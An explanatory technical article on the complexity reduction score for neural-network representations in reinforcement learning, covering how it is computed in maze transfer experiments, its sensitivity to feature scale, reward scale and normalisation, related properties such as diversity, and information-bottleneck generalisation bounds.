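# Complexity reduction in learned representations: how to measure it and when it helps transfer in reinforcement learning

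## What a representation is and what it means to simplify one

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that learns from a numerical reward which actions to take in its environment. Many agents are neural networks. The early layers turn each raw observation, such as a camera image or a game screen, into a vector of numbers, and the later layers compute values or actions from that vector. The vector is the agent's representation, and its entries are the features. A good representation should make the rest of the problem simpler, and the agent should be able to reuse it on the next task. Complexity reduction measures how much a set of features simplifies the problem. *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) introduced it, along with several other measurements, to find out which features help an agent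 learn a new task.

### An agent in a small maze

Their main experiment takes place in a maze of 15 by 15 cells, some of them walls. The agent receives the maze as a colour image with one pixel per cell, or 675 numbers. The image shows where the agent is but not where the goal is. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall has no effect. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other step earns 0. A state is a situation the agent can be in, here one of the 173 open cells.

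Since almost every step earns nothing, the immediate reward is a poor guide to where to go. The agent needs the value function, which gives for each state the total reward it can expect from there onwards, with distant rewards counting for less. If R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1, the value of a state s is

V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here E is the average over chance events while the agent follows a given policy, a rule for choosing actions. The discount in the maze is 0.99, so for an agent that takes the shortest route, a cell d steps from the goal has the value 0.99^(d−1). This is 1 for a cell next to the goal, about 0.91 at ten steps, and about 0.76 at twenty-eight.

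The agent in these experiments is a DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates a value for each of the four actions in each state. After a step, it compares its estimate for the action it took with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, and adjusts the network's weights to narrow the gap. The value of a state is the largest of its four action values.

The network consists of an encoder and a head. The encoder has two convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and another layer that reduces the result to 32 numbers, called the features. The head passes the features through two layers of 64 units and outputs the four action values. The experimenter chooses where the encoder ends and the head begins. In their tests on Atari video games, which used a stronger descendant of DQN called Rainbow, Wang and colleagues ended the encoder after the third convolutional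 layer, which gave them 3,136 features. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same division and allow for a head that outputs actions directly instead of values.

### Reusing the features

When the goal moves to another cell, the agent faces a new task. The walls, moves and images stay the same, but the values change. The agent learns its encoder on the source task and reuses it on a target task. In representation transfer, the experimenter copies the encoder from the source task, freezes it, and replaces the old head with a new one trained on the target task. The experimenter then compares this agent with one that learns both encoder and head from scratch on the target task. If the agent with the old features learns faster, the features transfer. If it learns more slowly, that is negative transfer. The test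 is deliberately strict. Wang and colleagues argue that if an agent can beat learning from scratch only by further adjusting the encoder or by also keeping the old head, it is fair to doubt that it learned a representation at all.

Zero-shot generalisation differs from transfer. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term only for a policy that must act in conditions it did not train on, with no further training and no data from those conditions. Its recurring example is Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, where researchers usually train agents on 200 levels and test them on the full range. The maze agent gets 100,000 steps of practice on each new goal, so its test measures transfer.

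The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Miahi, 2022) analyses the same kind of maze experiment but calls it generalisation. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses "zero-shot reinforcement learning" in a different sense. The agent first explores an environment without rewards, then receives a sample of states labelled with a new reward and must immediately produce a good policy. It gets data from the new task but does not train on it.

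The successor representation gives a way to describe how similar two tasks are. For an agent starting from a given state and following a given policy, it is a list with one entry for every state in the environment, and each entry is the discounted number of future visits the agent will make to that entry's state. In a corridor of three cells A, B and C, where the agent always steps right, the episode ends at C and the discount is 0.9, the list for A is (0, 1, 0.9) and the list for B is (0, 0, 1).

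A state's value is the sum of its list's entries, each multiplied by the reward in the corresponding state. With a reward of 1 at C, cell A has a value of 0.9. If the reward is at B instead, A has a value of 1, and the visits don't need to be recounted. Dayan (1993) proposed the idea in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, arguing that an agent should treat two states alike to the extent that what follows them is alike. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that the list holds for only one policy and goes out of date when the environment's layout changes. They count visits from the next state on, as the corridor example does, while Wang and colleagues also count the present state, which would make A's list 1, 0.9, 0.81. Wang and colleagues compute these lists for the best policy towards each goal and use them to rank the 173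 target tasks by similarity to the source task.

A common extension counts features instead of states. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses it to separate what an agent knows about an environment's dynamics from what it knows about the rewards, so that the agent can reuse its knowledge of the dynamics when the rewards change.

### The hope, and what can go wrong

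The agent trains for a long time on the source task in the hope that its encoder will learn features that do the hard part of the problem. The head would then have only a simple function to learn on the next task, and should learn it quickly. In the Atari tests, the source phase lasted 200 million frames and the target phase only 10 million, so it helps a lot if the encoder has already done some of the work.

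*RAIL* (2026) trains encoders that map a teacher's and a student's different observations of the same environment into a common feature space. It then freezes the encoders after a first task and trains a new policy on top of them for a second task, using only the teacher's observations. In three environments, the new policy did nearly as well on the second task as a system that learned that task from scratch. The student could also use the new policy, even though it was trained without the student's observations.

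Features can also look simple for a bad reason. Miahi illustrates this with a T-shaped maze in which a dog has to reach a bone. Cells of the same colour look identical to the dog, so it does the same thing in all of them. If the cells along the stem are green and those on the way up to the bone are blue, the dog only has to learn to go right in green cells and up in blue ones. It struggles with another simple colouring, in which cells that call for different moves look the same.

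The bad colouring in that example already lowers performance on the first task, which makes it easy to catch. A simplification that is harmless on the source task but severely harmful on later ones is harder to catch. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) constructs one from a three-by-three grid in which the agent earns a reward by stepping from the middle column into the right-hand one. The row never matters, so each column can be merged into a single state, leaving three states instead of nine. All nine cells can also be merged into one state. The agent then can't tell where it is, but moving right earns a reward a third of the time on average and no other move earns any, so it still learns to go right, which is optimal.

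Suppose the task changes so that a different column gives the reward and a barrier is in a different place. The agent now has to know its column to decide between left and right. The three-state version still works, and the agent needs only a new policy on top of it. The one-state version cannot support a good policy, even though it has fewer states and led to equally good behaviour on the first task. Lehnert and colleagues point out that the three-state version would not help on later tasks whose structure runs along rows.

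*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) finds the same failure in simulated combination locks. Each lock has its own best policy, and merging states that have similar values on one lock gives the wrong groups for any other lock.

The same coincidence can occur in the 15-by-15 maze. If the source goal is at row 9, column 9, in an open stretch of floor, the cells at (5, 7) and (6, 6) are both six steps from it. In both cells, moving down or right brings the agent closer and moving up or left takes it farther away, so their four action values are identical. An encoder could give the two cells the same features and lose nothing on the source task. But if the next goal is at (4, 7), the cell at (5, 7) is one step away and the cell at (6, 6) is three steps away.

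A new head cannot repair this, because it receives only the features. If two observations have the same features, the head gives the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about at least one if the new task needs different answers. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) builds a general theory on this point. For any list of future tasks, it defines the coarsest description of the input that still supports every task on the list, and it proves that adding tasks can never make that description coarser. We therefore cannot say whether a representation transfers without specifying the new tasks.

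Their experiments concern image classification, so the numbers do not carry over to reinforcement learning, but they show that source performance can hide the problem. Across nine pairs of encoders matched on the source task, source performance differed by 0.0036 on average, while performance on new tasks with few labelled examples differed by 0.1718. In a second experiment, Meng and colleagues scrambled the features in a reversible way that varied between images, so no information was lost. Performance on the new task fell from 0.4096 to 0.0154, and undoing the scrambling restored it to exactly 0.4096. Features can therefore contain all the information a new task needs and still be nearly useless to the head.

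### Two meanings of "simpler"

"A simpler representation" can therefore mean two things, which are often confused. The first is a value function that is smoother over the features, so value changes slowly across feature space and is easy for the head to fit. The complexity reduction score measures this by averaging how steeply value changes between pairs of states. The second is input compression, where the features keep less of the observation, measured in bits, dimensions or merged states. Echchahed and Castro likewise list smoothness of value and insensitivity to irrelevant detail as separate properties of a good representation.

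An encoder can make the value function smoother without discarding information. Suppose an encoder outputs the agent's row and column, and two cells lie on either side of a wall one cell thick. One is 3 steps from the goal and the other, because of the detour, is 23 steps away. Their values are about 0.98 and 0.80, but their features are only 2 apart, so value changes by about 0.09 per unit of feature distance. If the encoder also outputs the number of steps to the goal, the two cells are about 20 apart in feature space, and the slope between them drops to about 0.009. The value function is then ten times smoother between these cells, and the encoder has discarded nothing, since the features still include row and column.

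For the reverse case, suppose the maze is repainted at the start of every episode in one of a thousand colours, chosen at random. An encoder that outputs only row and column compresses the input by discarding the colour, which is irrelevant to the goal. But the value function is as steep at the wall as before, so the head still has to learn very different values for two neighbouring points in feature space.

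Trained networks also seem to separate the two. Wang and colleagues compared encoders that end in the standard ReLU activation, which sets negative numbers to zero, with encoders that end in a fuzzy tiling activation (FTA). FTA sorts each of the 32 numbers into one of 20 bins, producing 640 features, most of them zero. Every FTA encoder scored higher than every 32-feature ReLU encoder on both complexity reduction and diversity. Diversity is high when states with similar values still get different features, so the encoders with smoother value functions also distinguished more between states. This evidence is only suggestive, because diversity is an indirect sign of how much of the input survives.

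### From designed features to measured ones

Researchers were asking what makes features good before deep learning, when they mostly chose features by hand. Tile coding lays several offset grids over the state space and switches on one feature per grid. The Fourier basis describes a state by waves of different frequencies, and proto-value functions derive features from a map of which states lead to which. These designs aimed for properties such as orthogonality and sparsity. Orthogonal features do not duplicate one another. Sparse features, of which only a few are active at a time, reduce computation and limit how much learning about one state disturbs the others. But the hand-designed features did not adapt to the task, and the designs scaled poorly to inputs as large as images. Some early work learned features instead. In *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, Dayan found that a network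 did better on a grid task when it learned its own coding of the task.

In deep reinforcement learning, designers usually stopped specifying the properties of features and let training determine them, expecting good features to emerge if the training problem was rich enough. To enrich the problem, they trained on many tasks at once or added auxiliary tasks such as predicting the next state. They usually judged the features by performance on a held-out task or by visualizing them. Neither method does much to explain why one network's features transfer and another's do not.

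Wang and colleagues trained 150 encoder networks with different activations and auxiliary tasks, tested each on all 173 goals (25,950 combinations), and measured six properties of the learned features. Two of these, orthogonality and sparsity, date from the era of hand-designed features. The other four were diversity, complexity reduction, how close together the features place consecutive states, and how little an update for one state disrupts the estimates for others. Complexity reduction is the only one that directly measures how hard a function the head must learn from the features.

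## Computing the complexity reduction score

To compute complexity reduction, an experimenter samples states, measures how fast the head's output changes between the features of each pair of states, and averages over all pairs. The arithmetic takes a few lines, but it is harder to know what the result depends on, including the sample, the other encoders in the study and the units of the features.

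### From the Lipschitz constant to the score

Write φ for a feature vector and V(φ) for the value the head computes from it, meaning the largest of its action values. V is Lipschitz with constant L if, for any two feature vectors φ and φ′,

|V(φ) − V(φ′)| ≤ L · ‖φ − φ′‖

where ‖φ − φ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. L acts as a speed limit: a move of one unit through feature space can change the value by at most L. The Lipschitz constant of V is the smallest L that satisfies the inequality, which is the steepest slope between any two points.

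The connection to learning runs through Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. Take a fixed sample of inputs, give each one a random label of +1 or −1, and look for the function in the set that matches the labels best. If a good match exists however the labels fall, the set can fit pure noise, and a learner needs a lot of data to pick the right function from it. The complexity of the set is the average quality of that best match. Wang and colleagues start from a known result about composed functions:

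complexity(V ∘ φ) ≤ L · complexity(φ)

V ∘ φ is the whole network, consisting of the encoder φ followed by the head V, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the head. The whole network has to be complex enough to represent the task's value function. If L is small, most of that complexity must be in the encoder, and the head should be quick to learn.

This argument motivates the score but does not prove that it works. The basic inequality applies when V takes a single number, but the maze agent's head takes 32 or 640. *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (2016) extends the inequality to vectors, but adds a factor of √2 and a contribution from every feature to the right-hand side. *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity* (2019) gives a variant that uses only the most complex single feature, but multiplies it by a factor that grows roughly with the square root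 of the number of features. The inequality also holds the head fixed and lets the encoder vary, whereas in representation transfer the experimenter freezes the encoder and trains the head.

For a trained network, the slope between the states i and j is easy to compute:

slope(i, j) = |V(φᵢ) − V(φⱼ)| / ‖φᵢ − φⱼ‖

The largest slope in a sample of N states would be an estimate of L. Wang and colleagues take the mean over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs instead:

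L_rep = 2 / (N(N − 1)) · Σ slope(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j

Since a low L_rep is good, they flip it and rescale it:

complexity reduction = 1 − L_rep / L_max

L_max is the largest L_rep that any representation in the comparison reaches at any point in training. An encoder therefore scores 0 when its L_rep equals L_max, and 1 when the value never changes over its representation. The values come from the head trained with the encoder on the source task.

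### The sample, the average and the normaliser

Wang and colleagues use N = 1,000. They run a random policy in the maze for 1,000 episodes, then sample 1,000 of the recorded transitions (state, action, reward, next state) at random. Complexity reduction uses only the states, but some of the other properties also use the rest of the transition. A thousand states make 499,500 pairs. Miahi, who measured the properties every 10,000 training steps, found that this many pairs took too much computation and instead averaged the results over ten random batches of 100 transitions, or 49,500 pairs in total.

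The score depends on which policy collects the sample, because an average slope is taken over a distribution of inputs. *Efficient Agnostic Learning with Average Smoothness* (2023) defines it this way, so the same function can be smooth on average under one distribution and rough under another. The choice of policy hardly matters in the maze, where episodes start in random cells and a random walker reaches every part. It matters more in environments where the interesting states come late. Wang (2020), in *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, an earlier master's thesis from the same project, also used a game called Picky Eater, a grid of four rooms in which green fruit earns 1 and red fruit costs 1. To get enough states with some fruit already gone, Wang collected the sample with the trained agent, which took a random action a tenth of the time. Miahi suggests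 adjusting the sample size to the environment, or using logged data where it exists.

The score uses an average partly because the maximum, which the theory calls for, cannot be measured from a sample. *MaxGain* (2018) points out that sampled pairs give only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and that the result depends a lot on how the pairs are chosen. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) also uses a finite sample only as a lower bound, and takes the product of the layers' separate bounds as its upper bound. That product is easy to compute, but *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of smoothness in heavily compressed language models, describes it as significantly loose. The same study recommends the average gradient as the more practical estimate, although that average is not strictly a Lipschitz constant.

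The average is also more practical because Miahi's small batches estimate the same average as the full sample, only with more noise, whereas the maximum over a small batch tends to be too low.

Wang and colleagues also had an empirical reason to use the average slope instead of the maximum, which the 2020 thesis had used. They found that the average produced larger differences between representations and correlated better with transfer. For example, a value surface that is gentle except for a single cliff can have the same maximum slope as one that is steep everywhere, but its average slope is lower. The correlation with transfer may partly reflect how they chose the score, since they picked the version that correlated best and then used it to study transfer.

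Some theory supports averaging. *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) defines a local slope at each point and proves that the mean of these slopes can replace the Lipschitz constant in generalisation guarantees. The mean can be much smaller than the maximum, so the guarantees can be much tighter. L_rep, however, averages over all pairs of states, near and far, and most pairs in a maze are far apart. If the 1,000 sampled states are spread evenly over the 173 cells, the two cells on either side of a thin wall account for only about 33 of the half million pairs. Much of the difficulty of fitting a head may come from walls like that, but L_rep would barely reflect them.

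A smaller choice concerns which values to compare. Wang and colleagues compare the best action value in one state with the best in the other. Miahi takes the largest difference over all actions:

max over a of |Q(φᵢ, a) − Q(φⱼ, a)|

where Q(φ, a) is the head's value for action a. Consider the two cells next to a goal in the middle of a corridor, one on its left and one on its right, with a discount of 0.9. Both have the value 1, so the published slope between them is 0. But moving right is worth 1 in the left-hand cell and 0.81 in the right-hand one, so Miahi's difference is 0.19. That version reflects that the head has to tell the two cells apart in order to act. It can never give a smaller slope than the published one, and a reader comparing raw numbers has to know which of the two a study used.

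The score is normalised by L_max, the value for the worst encoder in the study, so a score of 0.9 means "a tenth as steep as the worst encoder in this study". Studies with different worst encoders have different scales, so their scores can't be compared directly.

### Four cells in a corridor

In a corridor of four cells with a discount of 0.9, the cell next to the goal has the value 1, and the others have 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. If the head has learned these values exactly, the six pairs of cells differ in value by 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, 0.09, 0.171 and 0.081, which adds up to 0.903. These differences are the same for every encoder, so only the distances between features can change L_rep.

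- One-hot features: four numbers, with a 1 for the agent's cell and 0 for the others. Any two cells are √2 ≈ 1.414 apart, so L_rep = 0.903 / (6 × 1.414) ≈ 0.106.
- Position: a single number, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The slopes are 0.1, 0.095, 0.0903, 0.09, 0.0855 and 0.081, and their mean is about 0.090.
- The value itself: a single number, 1, 0.9, 0.81 or 0.729. The feature distance equals the value difference, so every slope is 1.
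- Ten times the value: 10, 9, 8.1 or 7.29. Every slope is 0.1.

If these four encoders make up the whole study, L_max is 1.

| Features | Steepest slope | L_rep | Complexity reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-hot | 0.192 | 0.106 | 0.894 |
| Position | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.910 |
| Value | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Ten times the value | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.900 |

The last two encoders hold exactly the same information, and in both cases a head with a single weight solves the task. The weight is 1 for the first encoder and 0.1 for the second. The first encoder already outputs the answer, so the head only has to copy its input, yet this encoder scores 0, the worst possible score. The other encoder ranks second overall.

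The inequality that motivates the score shows this problem. Multiplying every feature by ten lets the head give the same values with a slope a tenth as steep, so L falls by a factor of ten. The complexity of the features rises by the same factor, which leaves the product on the right-hand side unchanged, but the score changes because it uses only L.

In this example, the scores also depend heavily on the normaliser, L_max, which can change even when the features being scored do not. Removing the value encoder from the study lowers L_max to 0.106. The one-hot features then score 0 instead of 0.894, position scores 0.151 and ten times the value scores 0.060. Adding an encoder that outputs a tenth of the value to the original four instead raises L_max to 10. One-hot, position, value and ten times the value then score 0.989, 0.991, 0.9 and 0.99, so they look almost equally good.

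Miahi's plots of raw L_rep suggest that feature scale is a real concern for trained networks, not only for made-up ones. The values run from about 0.07 to 5.06 for the ReLU encoders with 32 features, and from close to 0 to about 0.03 for the FTA encoders. All of these agents had solved the source task, so their heads should have learned roughly the same values, and much of the seventyfold spread among the ReLU encoders must then come from feature distances. True values in the maze lie between 0 and 1, so a slope of 5 between two cells means that their features are at most 0.2 apart. The steep encoders could be putting very different cells almost on top of one another, which is the defect the score is meant to find, or all their features could be small numbers. L_rep would be high either way. FTA outputs always lie between 0 and 1, with some of them at 1, while nothing stops ReLU features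 from shrinking, so part of FTA's lead on this score may come from the scale of its features.

### Other ways to get a misleading score

A constant value function gets a perfect complexity reduction score of 1 because all its slopes are 0, although the agent has learned nothing. An agent that has learned very little scores close to 1. Wang found this problem in Picky Eater after transferring frozen encoders to a task where red fruit was rewarding. Some encoders that transferred badly still scored well because their new heads had learned only small values, which produce small slopes. In the later maze experiments, Wang and colleagues saved an encoder only after its agent had finished 100 consecutive episodes within 100 steps each. This rules out untrained networks on the source task, but it doesn't prevent the problem when the score is computed on a hard target task.

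The slope is 0/0 when two states have identical features, because they also get the same value. This happens often in a small environment. A sample of 1,000 states from 173 cells must contain at least 2,405 pairs of states from the same cell. The published formula has no rule for these pairs, and the 2020 thesis skips them. Miahi also used the slope as a training objective and, in that objective, added 0.00000001 to the denominator, which turns 0/0 into 0.

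The choice between skipping 0/0 pairs and counting them as zero makes little difference for two visits to the same cell, but it matters when the encoder has merged different cells. Suppose an encoder outputs 0 for the first two cells of the corridor and 1 for the last two, and the head learns the average value of each half, 0.95 and 0.7695. Four pairs then have a slope of 0.1805, and the other two are 0/0. Skipping those two gives an L_rep of 0.181. Counting them as zero gives 0.120, so under this rule an encoder improves its score by merging states.

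Reward scale enters in the same way as feature scale. If the goal pays 10 instead of 1, all values and all slopes are ten times larger. Within one task this cancels out, because L_max grows too. Between tasks it does not. Wang and colleagues report raw L_rep for their Atari agents before and after training:

| Game | Random encoder | Trained encoder | Random divided by trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
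| Breakout | 6.034 | 0.229 | 26 |
| Space Invaders | 6.908 | 0.228 | 30 |
| Freeway | 4.178 | 0.029 | 144 |

Each L_rep is an average over five representations. The two values in a row can be meaningfully compared because both encoders belong to the same game and have the same architecture, though training may have changed the size of the features as well as their arrangement. The games have different rewards, so comparing values down a column doesn't show which game's features are simpler, even though Freeway's 0.029 is about an eighth of Breakout's 0.229.

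Finally, the score depends only on the values of the source task, so it can miss features that are too close together for a new task. Take again the two cells on either side of a goal in a corridor, with a discount of 0.9. Both have the value 1, so the slope between them is 0 even if an encoder puts their features only 0.001 apart. When the goal moves to the cell just beyond the left-hand one, their values become 1 and 0.81, and the slope between the same features rises to 190.

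### Repairs and what they cost

Dividing each feature distance by the largest one in the sample, and each value difference by the largest value difference, removes the effect of scale. A feature equal to the value and a feature equal to ten times the value then both have an average slope of 1. Reward scale no longer affects the score either, and a head that outputs tiny but varied values no longer looks smooth. The score for a constant value function becomes undefined, because the largest value difference is zero, which is better than the perfect score it received before.

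But dividing by the maximum changes what the score measures. In the corridor, position and the value itself both score 1.00, and one-hot features score best, at 0.56, because all their distances equal the largest distance. One-hot features are a poor candidate for the simplest representation, since what a linear head learns about one cell doesn't affect its estimate for any other. The division also makes the score sensitive to outliers, because a single state with unusual features shrinks all the other distances.

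Feature scale has some effect on learning. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, a linear head learns faster from larger features, because one update changes its prediction for a state in proportion to the squared length of the feature vector. Wang and colleagues tuned the step size separately for each kind of agent on each target task, which removes much of that advantage. This largely corrects for scale in their transfer test, but their score has no such correction.

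Reporting raw L_rep alongside the score takes almost no extra work and lets readers recompute the score with another normaliser. It also shows differences that a poorly chosen L_max hides. With an L_max of 5.06, for example, raw values of 0.07 and 0.03 give scores of 0.986 and 0.994, which look nearly equal even though the first raw value is more than twice the second. However, raw L_rep has no upper limit or natural unit, and it still depends on feature scale and reward scale, so it is useful mainly for comparing encoders of the same kind on the same task.

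The dependence on the source task can be addressed with extra training. The 2020 thesis tried this by training a new head on the target task and computing the slopes from that head's values. For encoders trained without an auxiliary task, the score fell when the goal moved to a distant corner. But the experimenter has to train on the target task first, and by then already knows how well the features transfer, so the score can help explain the result but can't predict it.

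### Diversity

The value encoder in the corridor is an extreme case of specialisation, as its features contain the source task's value function and nothing else. Diversity is meant to catch this. It uses the same two distances as complexity reduction. Write dv(i, j) for the value difference between two states and ds(i, j) for the distance between their features:

diversity = 1 − (1/N²) · Σ min( [dv(i, j) / max dv] / [ds(i, j) / max ds + 0.01], 1 )

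The sum runs over all N² ordered pairs, including each state with itself. A pair counts towards specialisation when its feature distance is small relative to its value difference, and towards diversity when its features are far apart but its values are close. The 0.01 prevents division by zero, and the cap at 1 keeps a few pairs with very large ratios from dominating the sum.

Diversity divides by the largest distances, so scale has no effect on it. In the corridor, the one-hot features score 0.588, position scores 0.280, and the value and ten times the value both score 0.266. Complexity reduction ranked them differently, with position first and ten times the value above one-hot. Position has low diversity because in a corridor it is nearly a rescaled copy of the value. In a two-dimensional maze, where many cells share a value, row and column would score higher. The lowest scores would be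 closer to 0 with a larger sample. Here, four of the sixteen ordered pairs match a state with itself, and these always count as fully diverse. Without them, the scores would be 0.45 for one-hot, 0.04 for position and 0.02 for the value.

When two values are exactly equal, the numerator is 0 and the pair counts as diverse, no matter how close the features are. The head always gives equal values to cells that an encoder has merged. The encoder that collapses the corridor into two halves therefore scores 0.505, well above position, which keeps all four cells apart. High diversity does not guarantee that an encoder has kept the input, and finding out how much it discarded requires measuring that directly.

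The 2020 thesis defined diversity differently, as one minus the correlation between feature distances and value distances. The value encoder then scores exactly 0, but one-hot features have no score because their distances are all equal, which makes the correlation undefined.

Although the two scores give very different rankings in the corridor, they mostly agree in trained networks. Across the encoders in Miahi's maze experiments, complexity reduction and diversity had a correlation of 0.90. Both fall when features lie close together relative to the values, and that may be all that varied much among those networks. A study that reports both scores therefore has less independent evidence than it seems to.

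### The other four properties

Dynamics awareness is high when consecutive states have similar features and unrelated states do not. For each sampled state, the experimenter measures the distance from its features to those of the next state and to those of a random state, adds up each kind over the sample, and computes

dynamics awareness = (sum of random distances − sum of next-state distances) / sum of random distances

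In a corridor of 100 cells where every step moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, representing each cell by its position gives a score of 0.97. One-hot features give a score of about 0 because they put all cells equally far apart. The score can be computed without choosing a task because it doesn't use a value function.

Orthogonality is one minus the average absolute cosine between the feature vectors of two states:

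orthogonality = 1 − average over pairs of |φᵢ · φⱼ| / (‖φᵢ‖ ‖φⱼ‖)

One-hot features score 1, and any encoder with a single positive feature scores 0 because all its feature vectors point the same way. With a linear head, updating the estimate for one state doesn't change the estimate for another if their feature vectors are orthogonal.

Sparsity is the share of feature values that are zero, averaged over the sampled states. The one-hot corridor features have a sparsity of 0.75. A high score can come from well-separated features, but also from dead features, which are useless because they are zero for every state.

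Non-interference measures how little learning in some states damages the estimates in others. DQN compares its estimates with targets from a second copy of the network, which it refreshes every 64 steps in the maze. For each 64-step interval, the experimenter computes the squared gap between estimate and target on the sampled transitions, once with the weights from the start of the interval and once with those from the end, and takes the average increase. Interference is the mean of this increase over the tenth of intervals where it is largest. Non-interference is 1 minus the ratio of this interference to the largest interference of any representation in the study, so, like complexity reduction, it depends on which representations the study includes. Computing interference requires a record of training, while L_rep and the other four properties need only the sample and the current network,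 although L_max also uses earlier points in training.

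## Measuring how much of the input is discarded

Researchers measure how much of the observation an encoder discards by counting bits, dimensions or distinct states. Complexity reduction and diversity, which depend on distances between features, don't measure this loss. The three counts can give different results for the same encoder, and each relates differently to how much data the head will need.

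### Counting bits

The entropy of an observation X is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

If the maze agent is equally likely to be in any of the 173 cells, the entropy is log₂ 173, or about 7.43 bits. The mutual information between the observation and the features Z is the part of this uncertainty that the features remove:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

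where H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen Z. An encoder that gives every cell its own features keeps all 7.43 bits. In the maze repainted in a thousand random colours, the observation carries 17.40 bits, and the row-and-column encoder still keeps 7.43.

The doctoral thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Shwartz-Ziv, 2021) lists two attractive properties of the quantity. An invertible transformation of the features leaves it unchanged, and a later layer can never hold more information about the input than an earlier one. In the four-cell corridor, the one-hot, position, value and ten-times-value encoders therefore all keep 2 bits, although their complexity reduction scores range from 0 to 0.910. The encoder that collapses the corridor into two halves keeps 1 bit.

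The information bottleneck turns this count into a training objective. In the form that Kamatsuka and Yoshida (2026) give in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method*, the designer looks for the encoder that keeps the fewest bits about the input while keeping at least a set number of bits about a target Y. Replacing the requirement with a price β gives

minimise I(X;Z) − β · I(Y;Z)

In reinforcement learning, Y could be the value of a state or the best action in it. Since the features depend on Y only through the input, the total splits into a useful and a superfluous part:

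I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) + I(X;Z|Y)

If Y is the agent's cell in the repainted maze, an encoder that keeps the whole input retains 7.43 useful bits and 9.97 superfluous ones. The row-and-column encoder retains no superfluous bits.

Kamatsuka and Yoshida also use the identity that I(X;Z) equals the average divergence between the distribution of features for each input and a reference distribution over features, when the reference is chosen to minimise that average. Any other reference gives an overestimate, so a designer can pick a convenient one and minimise the resulting upper bound, as in training agents under a bit penalty.

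### What a bit is worth

The usual argument for discarding bits is the input-compression bound. As Shwartz-Ziv states it, with probability 1 − δ over m independent labelled examples,

(generalisation gap)² ≤ (2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2m

The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on the examples and the expected loss on new ones.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding generalization error with input compression*, explain why I(X;Z) appears as an exponent in the bound on the generalization gap. When the input has very many components, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^H(X) typical inputs. Each feature vector stands for about 2^H(X|Z) of them, so the encoder sorts the inputs into about 2^I(X;Z) groups. There are 2^K ways to assign yes-or-no labels to K groups. The textbook bound grows with the logarithm of the number of possible labelings, so it contains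 a term of about 2^I(X;Z).

With m = 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and natural logarithms, features that keep 10 bits have a gap of at most 0.227. Removing one bit lowers this bound to 0.161, and doubling the data to 20,000 examples instead lowers it to 0.160. Removing M bits therefore lowers the bound about as much as multiplying the data by 2^M. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once I(X;Z) exceeds log₂(2m), which is 14.3 bits for 10,000 examples.

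The theorem assumes inputs of very high dimension in which each component depends directly on only a few others, as neighbouring pixels might. It covers only typical inputs and requires that no label be certain. The maze violates the last assumption because the cell determines the value exactly. A DQN agent's successive transitions are also not independent examples, and its targets change as it learns. For these reasons, the bound applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

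The bound also assumes that the encoder is fixed before the examples are seen. Suppose an encoder learns from the same examples and memorises the label of each one. Its features take one bit, and the head only has to copy it. The bound then allows almost no gap, but on new inputs the feature is a guess. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) shows that no guarantee of this kind exists when the features come from the training data. Shwartz-Ziv acknowledges the problem and argues that ordinary gradient training avoids it. Real networks don't seem to memorise in so few bits. When Galloway and colleagues trained a network to fit random labels perfectly, the lower estimate of its mutual information was 9.2 bits, compared with 8.3 bits for the true labels.

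This objection mostly does not apply to representation transfer, because the experimenter freezes the encoder before the head sees any data from the target task. But Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove a bound for fixed encoders and show that reaching an error of 1% can take 2^100 examples even when the distribution has an entropy of only 2 bits. This can happen when many inputs are individually rare. For example, an input that has one common value 98% of the time and is otherwise one of 2^90 equally likely values has an entropy of only 1.94 bits. If the rare values have random labels, a learner that has not seen most of them gets about half of them wrong, which is about 1% of all cases.

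Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, call the original bound a conjecture with an incomplete proof, and prove a different one. For a fixed encoder and n examples, the gap is at most of the order of

√( (I(X;Z|Y) + 1) / n )

up to logarithmic factors. Only the superfluous bits count, and they count linearly instead of exponentially. This changes the numerical reading a lot. Going from 10 superfluous bits to 9 saves about a tenth of the data, not half of it. They name transfer with frozen layers as a natural use of the result. For an encoder that learns from the same examples, they add a second term under the root, the number of bits that the encoder's weights hold about the training set. The memorising encoder has a large second term.

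All these bounds limit only the gap between performance on seen and unseen examples. An encoder that outputs a constant keeps 0 bits of information about the input and has almost no gap, because the head does about equally badly on both.

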